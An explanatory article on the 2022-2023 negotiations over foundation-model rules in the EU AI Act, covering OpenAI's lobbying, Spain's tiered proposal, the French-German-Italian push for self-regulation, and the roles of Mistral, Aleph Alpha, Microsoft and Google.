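# OpenAI and the 2023 negotiations over foundation models in the EU AI Act

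## The draft law and OpenAI's position before autumn 2023

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, the EU's institutions reached political agreement on it in December 2023, and it entered into force in August 2024. One of its most contested parts concerns foundation models, which are AI models that a developer trains on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. Examples include the GPT models behind ChatGPT, the chatbot of the American company OpenAI. In autumn 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the binding rules being negotiated for these models with codes of conduct. Two European developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, backed the three countries. The final law still contains binding duties, with light ones for all foundation models and heavier ones for the most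 capable. By autumn 2023, OpenAI had been lobbying on the Act for more than a year.

### A law about uses

The Commission's proposal classified AI systems by their use. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, attached strict duties to "high-risk" systems, required disclosure for chatbots and deepfakes, and left most other software alone. A system could be high-risk either because it was a safety component of a product that already needed an outside inspection under EU law, or because its use appeared in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses in eight areas that includes screening job applicants, marking exams and scoring credit.

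The provider of a high-risk system, meaning the company that puts it on the market under its own name, would have to manage the system's risks, control the quality of its training data, keep technical documentation, allow for human oversight and reach suitable levels of accuracy and cybersecurity. The provider would also have to complete a conformity assessment before sale, though for most Annex III uses it would do this itself.

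All of this depends on a system's "intended purpose", the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and documentation. A tool that ranks CVs has an obvious purpose. GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, can summarise, translate, answer questions or write a job advertisement, and OpenAI names no single purpose for it. Under the 2021 draft, the duties would have fallen on whichever company built GPT-3 into a recruitment product, although that company had no say over the training data and could do little to examine the model.

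BusinessEurope, the European employers' federation, objected that broad rules for general-purpose AI would contradict the Act's risk-based approach, and pointed out that the Commission's draft had not covered general-purpose AI. In *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, TIME correspondent Billy Perrigo (2023) reports that Microsoft and Google made a similar case, arguing that the heaviest burden should fall on companies that set out to apply AI to a high-risk use, not on those that build the general system. The member states and the European Parliament both came to disagree with industry, but in different ways.

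### Two positions for one negotiation

An EU law of this kind needs the approval of the elected European Parliament and of the Council, which represents the 27 national governments. Each first settles its own version. Small teams from both then meet the Commission in private, in talks called trilogues, to agree on a single text, which Parliament and Council must both approve. Approval in the Council normally requires at least 15 states with at least 65% of the EU's population, and four states with more than 35% can block it. The Council's negotiator therefore has to keep checking what the governments will accept.

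Parliament's lead negotiators were Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal. Spain negotiated for the Council. It took over the six-month presidency on 1 July 2023 and wanted a political agreement by the end of the year, according to the European criminal law journal eucrim (2023). The Commission has no vote on the outcome, but it brokers compromises and drafts wording for them. In these negotiations, the departments under Thierry Breton, the French commissioner for the internal market, did this work.

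The Council's version came first. A French presidency draft from May 2022 already had a separate title on general-purpose AI systems (Council of the EU, 2022). The Czech presidency reworked the draft in the second half of that year, and the member states' ambassadors agreed the final wording on 18 November, twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Ministers adopted it on 6 December.

That text, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), defined a general-purpose AI system as one that its provider intends for "generally applicable functions", such as speech recognition, question answering or translation, and that may be used in many contexts and inside many other systems. The definition included open-source software. Article 4b covered any such system that "may be used" as a high-risk system or as a component of one, a condition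 that nearly any capable language model meets. The provider would have to meet the high-risk requirements, carry out a conformity assessment by internal control, keep documentation for ten years and give companies further down the supply chain the information they need to comply. Since a general-purpose system has no fixed purpose, Article 4b required providers to read "intended purpose" as possible high-risk use.

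The requirements would apply only after the Commission adopted implementing acts, which are secondary rules that member states vote on. The Commission would have 18 months from the law's entry into force to adopt them. These acts would adapt the requirements to general-purpose systems after a consultation and an impact assessment. Article 4c exempted a provider from Article 4b altogether if the provider excluded all high-risk uses in its instructions, did so in good faith, and had no "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused".

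Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2023). ChatGPT had appeared by then, and its popularity had surprised EU legislators, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). Parliament's amendments, printed beside the Commission's wording on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, distinguished foundation models from general-purpose AI systems, which the Council had treated as one. A foundation model is trained on broad data at scale, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinct tasks. A general-purpose AI system can be used for many applications beyond those its maker specifically designed it for, and may contain a foundation model.

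The new Article 28b put duties on the provider of the model itself, whether it sold the model alone, built it into a product, offered access online or gave it away under an open-source licence. Before release the provider had to:

- identify and reduce the risks it could foresee, whether to people's safety, health and fundamental rights, to the environment, or to democracy and the rule of law, and document those that remained;
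- use only datasets that it had examined for suitability and bias;
- reach appropriate levels of performance, predictability, safety and cybersecurity, and test for them with the help of independent experts;
- limit energy use and make consumption measurable;
- write documentation that lets downstream companies comply, run a quality management system and register the model in an EU database.

Providers of generative models also had to disclose that a machine had produced the content, build in safeguards against illegal output and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

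A recital, one of the explanatory clauses that precede the articles, added that these duties did not make foundation models high-risk systems. The law firm Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) concluded that the Act's most onerous obligations would not apply to a model merely because it was a foundation model. In *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI*, on the draft of May 2023, the law firm Fieldfisher, however, called the duties extremely far-reaching and expected that GPT-3 and Google's PaLM 2 would probably have to leave the market immediately if the duties applied.

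The Council kept the high-risk label but left the attached requirements to be set later, and it let a provider avoid them through its terms of use. Parliament dropped the label, wrote the duties into the law itself and allowed no such exemption. Neither text reserved heavier duties for the most capable models, an idea that came to dominate the negotiations that autumn.

### What OpenAI asked for in 2022

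Three OpenAI employees first met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022. According to the Commission's record of the meeting, which Perrigo obtained through a freedom of information request, they worried that general-purpose systems would count as high-risk by default. A Commission source complained to Perrigo that the company "did not tell us what good regulation should look like". In September 2022 OpenAI sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page paper setting out its view of good regulation, which TIME published in June 2023.

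In its *White Paper on the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act*, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk by itself but acknowledged that customers could use it in high-risk ways. It addressed that danger by controlling access through its own online interface, which let it review who signed up, watch for abuse and stop repeat offenders. It would refuse a customer who wanted GPT-3 to decide whether an applicant was eligible for a job, but might accept one who wanted suggestions for the text of a job posting, which a person would then check.

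The paper's main drafting request concerned Article 4c, which the French presidency's consolidated text of June 2022 already contained. OpenAI believed that it qualified for the exemption but was concerned about the second paragraph, under which a provider lost the exemption if it had sufficient reasons to expect misuse. A company that studies how customers might abuse its system collects such reasons, so the clause could reward companies that avoid looking for misuse. OpenAI proposed deleting the clause and instead granting the exemption to providers that exclude high-risk uses, periodically assess the possibility of misuse and take reasonable measures against the risks.

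The point about incentives is fair, although a regulator could also read "sufficient reasons" objectively, so that a firm gained nothing by refusing to look. The proposed remedy was generous to OpenAI, because the exemption would have rested on the provider's own assessments and OpenAI said its practice already met the conditions. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights organisation, told Perrigo that the message was basically "trust us to self-regulate". The governments did not adopt the proposal. The Council of the EU's text of December 2022 kept the misuse clause, and Parliament's Article 28b has no exemption to which OpenAI's wording could apply.

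OpenAI fared better with Parliament, though perhaps not because of its lobbying. The draft report that Benifei and Tudorache presented in April 2022 would have added to Annex III any system whose text could "falsely appear to a person to be human generated and authentic", along with systems that make convincing fake audio or video of real people. OpenAI objected that this would make GPT-3 and its image generator DALL·E inherently high-risk, since both could in theory produce such content. It suggested relying on the Act's existing disclosure rule, Article 52, and amending it if necessary to require safeguards such as watermarks. Parliament's final position left the clause out, and its Article 28b refers generative models to Article 52. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups, told Perrigo. That was true of this clause,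 but Article 28b also introduced the safeguards against illegal content and the copyright summary, which OpenAI had not requested.

The Commission's draft required a new conformity assessment after every "substantial modification" of a high-risk system. OpenAI feared that this would delay safety fixes, such as an update to keep pace with new forms of hate speech. It wanted to exempt changes made for safety, with a duty to roll them back if they proved harmful. In a footnote it conceded that the rule might apply only to applications built on a general-purpose provider's models, and not to the provider itself. The Council's definition of "substantial modification" contains no exemption for safety changes. Parliament's recital 66 exempts security updates "provided that they do not amount to a substantial modification", a condition that removes much of the exemption's effect.

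OpenAI's last request concerned hiring and education. Annex III covered systems for "advertising vacancies" and "assessing students", and OpenAI did not want those words to cover a tool that drafts job descriptions or one that suggests exam questions to a teacher. It proposed limiting the wording to systems that make decisions about people or evaluate their performance. The Council added a filter that exempted any Annex III system whose output is "purely accessory" to a decision and therefore unlikely to pose a significant risk. Parliament's recitals refer to systems that make decisions or "materially influence" them. Leufer thought that an exemption added after September 2022 "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". Parliament's phrase covers more than OpenAI's, however, because a program that advises a human recruiter can materially influence a decision without making it.

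Resemblance of this kind is weak evidence of influence. For example, the Czech presidency proposed in July 2022 that the Commission be able to delete uses from the high-risk list. OpenAI welcomed that power in its White Paper two months later, and it appears in Article 7(3) of the Council's text. Microsoft and Google had also been pressing the general argument, and OpenAI told Perrigo that it had sent its comments at the request of policymakers. OpenAI's own request, to rewrite Article 4c, is the clearest test of its influence, and it got none of the changes it sought there.

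### Altman in London

The dispute became public in May 2023. On 16 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Congress that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems. Eight days later, on a tour of European capitals, he spoke to reporters at University College London about the AI Act. *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns* (Perrigo, 2023) reports him saying that OpenAI had "a lot" of criticisms, chiefly of the high-risk category. He said, "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating," and added that the company would try but that there were technical limits. He also called the law "not inherently flawed" and said that the details mattered.

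The complaint fitted the Council's text better than Parliament's May draft, which already had a separate Article 28b for foundation models. Altman seems to have expected the law to soften in any case. The draft "would be over-regulating", he said the same day, "but we have heard it's going to get pulled back". Tudorache told Reuters, in an interview carried by Daily Sabah, "I don't see any dilution happening anytime soon", and invited Altman to put the company's concerns to Parliament. Two sources told Reuters that Altman had just cancelled a visit to Brussels.

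Breton responded more sharply, tweeting on 25 May that "there is no point in attempting blackmail" and rejecting the idea that a clear framework was holding up generative AI in Europe (Malay Mail, 2023). The German broadcaster DW reported that he insisted the rules were not up for negotiation. A day later Altman tweeted that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and "of course" had "no plans to leave", which Courthouse News interpreted as an attempt to ease tensions. The Decoder, in *OpenAI has "no plans" to withdraw from EU, says Sam Altman* (2023), had never believed that OpenAI would leave, since doing so would have handed the European market to Google. Altman's original statement was conditional and may have been just a clumsy way of stating the obvious, but European politicians took it as a threat.

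Three weeks after the London remark, Parliament adopted Article 28b. An OpenAI spokesperson told Perrigo that the company supported the late introduction of foundation models as a separate category, a position that left open which duties should come with that category.

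## The tiered proposal and the revolt of France, Germany and Italy, October and November 2023

After a July trilogue on less controversial parts of the Act, the Commission orally suggested a compromise on foundation models at the next one, in Strasbourg on 2 and 3 October 2023. Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023), quoting the French news service Contexte, describes two tiers. All foundation models would follow practices such as documentation and testing, and those "with significant impact" would face further obligations, such as outside audits. One Commission source told Contexte that the dividing line was "not yet clear", and another that size could be a criterion.

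### Spain's three sets of duties

Spain developed the idea in a paper for the member states' ambassadors, which the Council of the EU dated 17 October. The paper described possible "landing zones" but contained no legal wording. Several of the proposed duties involved red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

| Covered | Trigger | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| All foundation models | Competence across a wide range of distinct tasks | Document the model and its training, evaluate it on standard benchmarks, inform downstream companies and let them test it |
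| "Very capable" foundation models | Computing power used in training, with no figure yet | The duties above, plus red-teaming by vetted outsiders, a system for assessing and reducing risks, and independent compliance checks |
| General-purpose AI systems used at scale | Provisionally 10,000 business users or 45 million end users | Red-teaming by vetted outsiders and a system for assessing and reducing risks |

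"Very capable" meant beyond the current state of the art and perhaps not yet fully understood. Since nobody could measure that directly, Spain proposed a proxy, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps) used to train the model. The threshold would match the strongest models expected in 2024 and 2025. A provider whose model reached it would have to notify a new AI Office but could argue that the model was not "very capable". In exceptional cases, the Office could also designate a model below the threshold. Spain conceded that the proxy was based on very recent research on large language models alone, and wanted the Commission to be able to replace it. The high threshold was aimed at OpenAI and its few closest rivals, not at any model Mistral had released.

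The paper also covered the exemption that OpenAI had tried to rewrite in 2022. A provider that excluded high-risk uses would have to take measures to detect and prevent them, which is close to what OpenAI had offered. The AI Office, hosted by the Commission, would enforce the rules on foundation models across the EU and could suspend a model as a last resort.

At the trilogue of 24 October, Parliament and the Council seemed to accept a tiered approach to regulating foundation models. *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023) reports that Parliament gave up its plan for uniform duties on all such models. Spain circulated a legal draft on 5 November. Under the draft, every provider would have to document its model's performance and limits and show that it complied with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models would also have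 to register them in an EU database, assess systemic risks and submit to audits. The Council wanted the Commission to define "most powerful" within 18 months of the law's entry into force, while Parliament wanted the criteria in the law itself.

Two days later Spain added a chapter on supervision. According to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023), only the Commission would investigate compliance with the duties and enforce them, and it could demand access to a model. Digital Watch's *EU Council’s Spanish presidency proposes governance framework for AI foundation models* notes that Spain provided for penalties but did not set their size.

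### The walkout

On 9 November the plan met opposition in the Council's telecommunications working party, where government officials prepare the Council's position. France and Germany, with Italy's support, opposed rules for foundation models. According to Mangin, in *‘AI Act’, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*, they wanted the law to regulate AI systems according to their risk and not to regulate the underlying models.

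Parliament's team walked out of a technical meeting the next day, Friday 10 November. Kohn and van Neerven place the objections and the walkout in a single meeting on 9 November, but Parliament does not sit in the Council's working parties. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, spoke of "last Friday as we in Parliament left the room" in an interview on Wednesday 15 November for IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023), published on Monday 13 November, also dates the walkout to Friday and attributes it to the Spanish presidency's lack of a clear negotiating mandate.

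Spain could not easily outvote the three governments, which needed only one more state to form a blocking minority. Zenner said that on the Friday he would have given the Act a 10% chance at most, but by Wednesday he thought its chances were about even. Benifei, who was negotiating for Parliament, said on 15 November that removing the rules from the text and leaving them to later decisions might break the deadlock but was "not the desired scenario".

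### What the three governments proposed

On 18 November, the day after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, France, Germany and Italy circulated a two-page non-paper (an informal position document) titled *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They accepted rules for general-purpose AI systems but opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models. For these models, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", building on principles that the G7 was developing. They also rejected a two-tier approach.

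The mandatory part was a model card, a public document describing how a model works, what it can do and its limits. It would follow best practice among developers. Examples of its contents were the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model), its intended use, the results of studies on bias, and red-teaming for security. An AI governance body "could" help write guidelines and "could" check the cards. Companies would have an easy way to report a developer that broke the code, and the authority would publish suspected violations.

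No sanctions would apply at first. After an observation period of unspecified length, the EU could set up a sanction system if developers had repeatedly broken the transparency requirements and failed to correct the breaches after others reported them. An impact assessment would have to come first. Because the process covered only breaches of transparency, a developer that published a thorough model card for a badly secured model would apparently never have triggered it.

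Bareis (2023), in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, dismissed the plan as lofty principles with no external check and no sanctions. That is slightly unfair, since the non-paper allowed for both, though only as options. For some time, a developer that published no model card would have faced nothing worse than publicity.

Parliament was hostile to the non-paper, which one official called "a declaration of war", according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). Voss argued that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, "which is exactly what we ask for in the AI Act" (Meyer, *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, 2023). The two sides were closer on what developers should do than on whether those duties should be enforceable.

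The Commission tried to build on that overlap in a text of 19 November. Kohn and van Neerven report that it replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", adopted the model cards and kept a stricter tier for models posing a "systemic risk", which would initially be identified by computing power. The Commission would draw up non-binding codes of practice to help developers comply. The text did not mention sanctions. Negotiators discussed it on 21 November without reaching agreement, but it became the basis for further talks.

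By 1 December the three governments no longer seemed equally committed. Table.Media reported that when the ambassadors met that Friday, France still held out for "regulated self-regulation" while other countries were somewhat more flexible. It also reported that Spain was confident it could bring all three back behind the Council's mandate.

### Mistral in Paris, Aleph Alpha in Berlin

Mistral was about seven months old when the talks broke down, and had some 22 employees. Cédric O, Emmanuel Macron's digital minister until 2022, led its lobbying on the Act. Fortune's *Mistral’s secret powerbroker keeps Europe’s AI hopes alive* (2025) lists him among the company's early advisers and major shareholders. In October he said that, depending on the law's final shape, "it could kill Mistral, it could allow Mistral to grow", as quoted in VentureBeat's *The EU AI Act passed, but Mistral parties*.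 As a minister in 2022, however, he had said "We need more regulation," according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying.

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, supplied the argument. On 4 October he compared the company's models to a programming language, which can be used to write ordinary software or malware. In Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023), he held the maker of an application responsible for distributing it safely, though he thought companies like his should supply tools for keeping models safe. On 16 November, two days before the non-paper, he said more bluntly, "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage" (reproduced in Willison, 2023). He argued that nobody regulates the programming language C even though it can be used to write malware, and that nothing in the behaviour of language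 models justified a different approach.

Macron had invited Mistral and another French start-up, Dust, to dinner at the Élysée Palace. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that he had told the state something one week and heard an announcement based on it the next. In the French Senate, the centrist Catherine Morin-Desailly accused O and Mistral of influencing the government's position to weaken the Act, PYMNTS reported.

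Aleph Alpha, whose funders included SAP and Bosch, was just as well connected in Berlin. Corporate Europe Observatory counts twelve meetings between the company and ministers or state secretaries from June to November 2023. Those it met included Chancellor Olaf Scholz and the economy minister, Robert Habeck. The company's founder, Jonas Andrulis, attended the cabinet's retreat at Meseberg in August. In lobbying papers obtained by the German group LobbyControl, the company argued that the law should cover only applications of AI models.

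In public Aleph Alpha asked for something different. On 24 October, the day of the trilogue, it signed European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023) with two other companies and an industry association. The signatories did not oppose tiers in principle, and proposed dividing models by openness. They accepted documentation and internal red-teaming for every foundation model. A developer that published its model, its risk documentation and a guide to responsible use would have no further duties. Developers of closed models would also need external red-teaming, a risk management system and regular independent audits. The proposal would have required far more than the non-paper, which came less than four weeks later, and the heavier duties would have fallen on OpenAI, which kept GPT-4 closed.

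They objected to the FLOP threshold, which they called inadequate, impractical and easy to circumvent. They had a point that it would become outdated quickly. But they mistook FLOP for a rate per second, when Spain meant the total number of operations used in training. Their claim that this total bears no relation to a model's capabilities is also too strong, and Spain had called it only a proxy.

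The German government took the simpler line of the lobbying papers. Volker Wissing, the digital minister, told Reuters that Europe had to regulate applications and not the technology to "play in the top AI league" (Euronews, *EU AI Act*, 2023). The resemblance is some evidence of the start-ups' influence, but BusinessEurope, Microsoft and Google had been using much the same argument before Aleph Alpha's ministerial meetings. The two start-ups' access and the timing are better evidence that they mattered, especially in France.

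Italy's motives are harder to establish. Italian officials met French and German colleagues and technology companies in October to discuss industrial cooperation on AI, and the common text refers to enabling "European players" to emerge, but neither fact explains why Italy in particular preferred self-regulation.

### Uses or technology

The three governments argued that risk arises when someone applies a model, so a risk-based law should regulate applications. This is correct for many of the Act's concerns. For example, whether a model discriminates against job applicants depends partly on how a recruiter uses it, and a developer cannot test every possible recruitment product.

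Mensch's comparison with C is less convincing. His company's Mistral 7B, released shortly before he spoke in October, could give detailed instructions for making a bomb, which Meta's Llama, ChatGPT and Google's Bard refused to do. Mensch said that leaving out moderation was deliberate and that application makers should add it, but someone who wants the instructions can download the model and use it without moderation.

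Other faults are easier for the developer to find, and a small company building on the model often lacks the bargaining power to demand the access it would need. In Verfassungsblog's *What's Missing from the EU AI Act* (2023), the legal scholar Philipp Hacker argues that fixing an error once in the model is cheaper than fixing it a thousand times in the products built on it. Bareis also warned that the non-paper would shift compliance and liability costs onto thousands of smaller companies and public agencies.

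Duties on models need not contradict a risk-based law either. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* points out that systemic risks are by nature not confined to one use, and that under the Commission's 2021 draft, suppliers of pre-trained models were already expected to cooperate with the companies that used them. The non-paper's signatories themselves asked developers to red-team their models and secure them against abuse, so they had accepted that some precautions belong with the developer. Their remaining objection was to making those precautions enforceable.

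### The cost to small developers

Compliance has fixed costs, such as lawyers and paperwork, which are a greater burden for a company with 22 employees than for Google. Hacker cites a study that put the expected cost of compliance at roughly 1% of total development costs for models trained with about 10^24 FLOP, where he places Bard and the original ChatGPT. That estimate is less reassuring for a company training much smaller models, because the same fixed costs make up a larger share of its development costs.

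On 1 December, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) published a compromise proposal that included a transparency report for all foundation models, and estimated the cost of each of the report's 16 items. It rated 13 of them "minimal" because developers already hold the information. The exceptions were describing the data sources, summarising the data, and explaining risks and the measures against them. The estimates were informal and excluded legal staff, probably the heaviest burden for a start-up. CRFM asked companies that complained of the cost to name the items they found onerous, which was a fair request given how little detail Mistral's public statements contained.

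Stanford's stricter tier would have required internal red-teaming, external audits and the reporting of harmful incidents. Unlike Spain, the centre wanted to place models in this tier according to their demonstrated impact on society, for example the number of applications or people using them, and to let the AI Office set and change the threshold. A new developer with few customers would stay out of the stricter tier however much computing power it used.

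The three governments' opposition to tiers is surprising, because tiers are an obvious answer to the worry about small firms. According to the Reuters report, the governments argued that lighter rules for smaller European providers could make customers trust those providers less. That is possible, particularly for a company selling to banks or ministries. But a small provider could voluntarily meet the stricter standard if its customers wanted it, while under uniform binding rules it would have no choice. The trust argument is also hard to reconcile with O's warning that the Act could kill Mistral.

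Smaller companies were divided. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized technology firms, supported requirements for foundation models, according to Stanford CRFM. Many such firms build on other companies' models and would have received the documentation without having to write it.

### European champions

Habeck feared that Europe could have "the best regulation but no European companies". Dependence on a few American suppliers is a real concern, and Mensch expected many European customers to want an alternative. But self-regulation was a poor way to provide one, because it would have freed OpenAI and Google from the same duties as European developers. Meyer explains that under the non-paper, the Act would have covered ChatGPT but not GPT-4, the model behind it. Spain's high threshold would have favoured European developers more, at least until they caught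 up.

Hacker thought money mattered more than exemptions and called for billions of euros in public investment in computing, chips and keeping talent in Europe. Another group of experts worried about the EU's standing as a regulator. In a letter to the German government on 28 November, which Bareis quotes, they warned that an Act without foundation models "would be regarded as a historic failure".

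### The two companies after the deal

Both companies found the law agreed in December acceptable. Mensch told Le Monde that it was "perfectly manageable", and Andrulis called it "fine" after "significant improvements on the finish line". Two days after the political agreement, Mistral announced a $415 million funding round that valued it at about $2 billion. The law apparently did not deter investors, but Mistral had just helped to soften it, so their confidence is little evidence of how the company would have fared under Parliament's Article 28b.

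In February 2024 Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, invested €15 million in Mistral and agreed to offer Mistral's models to its cloud customers. The partnership embarrassed politicians who had defended Mistral as a European alternative to American companies. MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* reported that the companies had been negotiating while Mistral was lobbying on the Act, and Green MEPs asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft. Mistral had its own reasons to want lighter rules, and the overlap is not evidence that Microsoft directed its lobbying. The deal showed how much a European developer could depend on American computing power, and exempting models from the Act would not have reduced that dependence.

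In 2024 Aleph Alpha shifted from competing with the large general-purpose models to making software that helps companies and public authorities use AI. The Act's duties for model developers did not apply until August 2025, so the cost of complying with them cannot have been the immediate cause of the shift. Mistral continued to develop its own models. In March 2025 Mensch still thought the Act premature and too focused on technology, but he told Bertuzzi (2025) that it was "in a workable state" and that Europe had bigger problems, such as its fragmented market.

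## OpenAI during the deadlock

Spain aimed its strictest duties at models like GPT-4, yet OpenAI apparently took no public position on the tiered rules between the start of October 2023 and the deal of 8 December. Its last known statement on the subject came in June, when a spokesperson told Perrigo that the company supported a separate category for foundation models. It is unknown what its staff told officials privately that autumn. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, lobbied on the tiers, but it had its own products to protect, so its papers are weak evidence of OpenAI's views.

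One later hint comes from Computing's *OpenAI expands lobbying team to shape AI regulation*, which draws on Financial Times reporting from June 2024. It says that OpenAI had opposed giving regulators access to pre-training data, the datasets from which a model first learns. The company considered the data used later to fine-tune a model for specific tasks a better indicator of risk. If OpenAI already thought so in autumn 2023, it had some reason to dislike a threshold based on computing power, most of which goes into pre-training. But Computing does not date the argument or connect it with the tiers.

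### Few people in Europe

OpenAI was not well equipped for a long negotiation in Brussels. Its global affairs team grew from three people at the beginning of 2023 to 35 by June 2024, according to Computing. David Robinson, its head of policy planning, recalled that senior people would ask for a conversation and "there was nobody who could pick up the phone".

By September 2023, OpenAI had an office in London, outside the EU, and had announced another in Dublin. Fortune's *OpenAI realizes that engaging with Europe, rather than threatening it* (2023) counted nine vacancies in Dublin, including a policy lead for Ireland and a media relations lead for Europe. OpenAI did not announce a Brussels office until October 2024, according to Sifted's *OpenAI confirms new office in Paris* (2024). Olga Nowicka was its EU policy lead in Brussels by spring 2024, but the German economic research institute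 ZEW's *Bio of Olga Nowicka* does not say when she started. Even in 2024, OpenAI's declared lobbying in Germany for the full year amounted to only a fifth of one full-time post and between €10,001 and €20,000, according to the German Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025).

OpenAI's small staff makes it less likely that the company ran a large, quiet campaign in the national capitals. It doesn't prove that OpenAI had little influence, since Altman was able to get a meeting with Macron in May, when OpenAI had no Paris office.

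Two trade association statements from late 2023 do not show what OpenAI wanted, though such groups often speak for companies that stay silent. On 27 November, six associations criticised the tiers in BSA's *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* (2023). They argued that labels such as "highly capable" and "high impact" were not clearly linked to risk and that the Act should regulate uses. They also opposed new copyright requirements, but they wanted a formal mechanism to make model developers and the companies deploying their models share information. OpenAI was not yet a member of BSA, a software industry association. It is absent from the member list in the congressional testimony of Goodloe (2023), from December, and BSA announced its membership in July 2024. Another signatory, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, had already written to the negotiators on 19 October,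 in CCIA Europe's *Asymmetric Regulation of Foundation Models in the EU AI Act* (2023).

### What the meeting registers show

*Byte by byte*, by the industry critic Corporate Europe Observatory, contains the most detailed count of AI lobbying in 2023. The transparency project Parltrack collected the data for it from meetings that members of the European Parliament had registered up to 12 October 2023. The researchers counted a meeting as about AI if its title or related field mentioned the subject in any language, and categorised the lobbyists using public information.

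They found 277 such meetings in 2023, of which 185, or two-thirds, were with companies and trade associations, up from 56% in 2019 to 2022. OpenAI had seven, about 2.5% of the total. Four of them took place in March, when Parliament was debating duties for general-purpose AI. Google and Microsoft had four each that month, and the American Chamber of Commerce had seven.

Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green MEP, told the researchers that when she met with OpenAI, the company demonstrated ChatGPT, assured her that it did "all they could to ensure safe AI", and asked for "flexibility". OpenAI's 2022 paper also combined assurances about its own practice with requests for looser wording.

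Senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI, 84 of them with industry, twelve with civil society and one with academics. Google alone had ten. Industry's share in this count was 87%, but Corporate Europe Observatory later gave a figure of 78% for 2023. Industry's share may therefore have fallen late in the year, unless the group changed its categories.

These numbers show that access was unequal, but they cover little of the deadlock. MEPs held 225 of the 277 meetings before Parliament voted in June, and the parliamentary data stop five days before Spain's paper on the tiers. They also leave out the national ministries, where the revolt began. Frequent meetings did not guarantee success even in Parliament, which adopted Article 28b three months after the busiest month of lobbying.

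### What Microsoft and Google asked for

Corporate Europe Observatory also obtained lobbying papers by Google, Microsoft and Meta from the trilogue period, mainly through freedom of information requests to the Swedish government. OpenAI may have sent papers to other governments, but none from this period has surfaced.

In a position paper dated 13 October, Microsoft asked that the Act focus "only on the most capable category of models on the market and anticipated". Spain's paper followed four days later, and Corporate Europe Observatory took the timing as proof of inside knowledge. But Microsoft need not have seen Spain's draft, because the Commission had suggested two tiers at the trilogue ten days before Microsoft's paper. Microsoft evidently learned quickly what was discussed at that closed meeting, which shows that it had good contacts but not necessarily that it had a leaked draft.

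Microsoft's request would have exempted less capable models but imposed duties on GPT-4, which Microsoft's own AI products depended on. However, Microsoft had tried to limit the duties themselves in an earlier paper, asking negotiators to remove the references to independent experts from Parliament's text and to exempt models that a company does not place on the market.

Google was more hostile to tiers. Its *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) recommended rejecting the category of "general purpose systems at scale", which Spain wanted to define by the number of users. The recommendation concerns this tier for widely used systems, although Corporate Europe Observatory reports that Google wanted to reject the tier for advanced models. For the most advanced models, Google proposed a code of practice that the Commission would write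 with industry and AI experts. If negotiators insisted on a tier, Google wanted it to depend on tested performance, with the details left to voluntary codes.

Its case against counting users was partly reasonable. A provider cannot know before release how many users a system will have, and a system with few users can do great damage if those users make decisions in critical sectors. But Google conceded that known risks might be more likely to cause harm when a system is deployed more widely, which is a good reason to examine popular systems more closely.

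Google also objected to the computing threshold, pointing out that two models trained with the same number of operations would not be equally safe if only one had been carefully tested. This is true, but the threshold was meant to decide which developers had to test, and Spain wanted it to cover models like the untested one in Google's example. Google's stronger point was that better training methods, and copying a larger model's behaviour into a smaller one, can give strong performance with less computing power. It acknowledged that its alternative had a practical weakness because benchmarks for dangerous capabilities were still immature.

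Both companies wanted to avoid mandatory external checks, but they disagreed on whether the law should single out the most capable models. Even American industry therefore had no single position for the three governments to adopt.

### The use of Altman's dismissal

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November without giving a reason. France, Germany and Italy circulated their non-paper the next day. The dismissal is unlikely to have prompted the non-paper, because the three governments had already opposed rules for foundation models on 9 November and could hardly have negotiated a joint text overnight.

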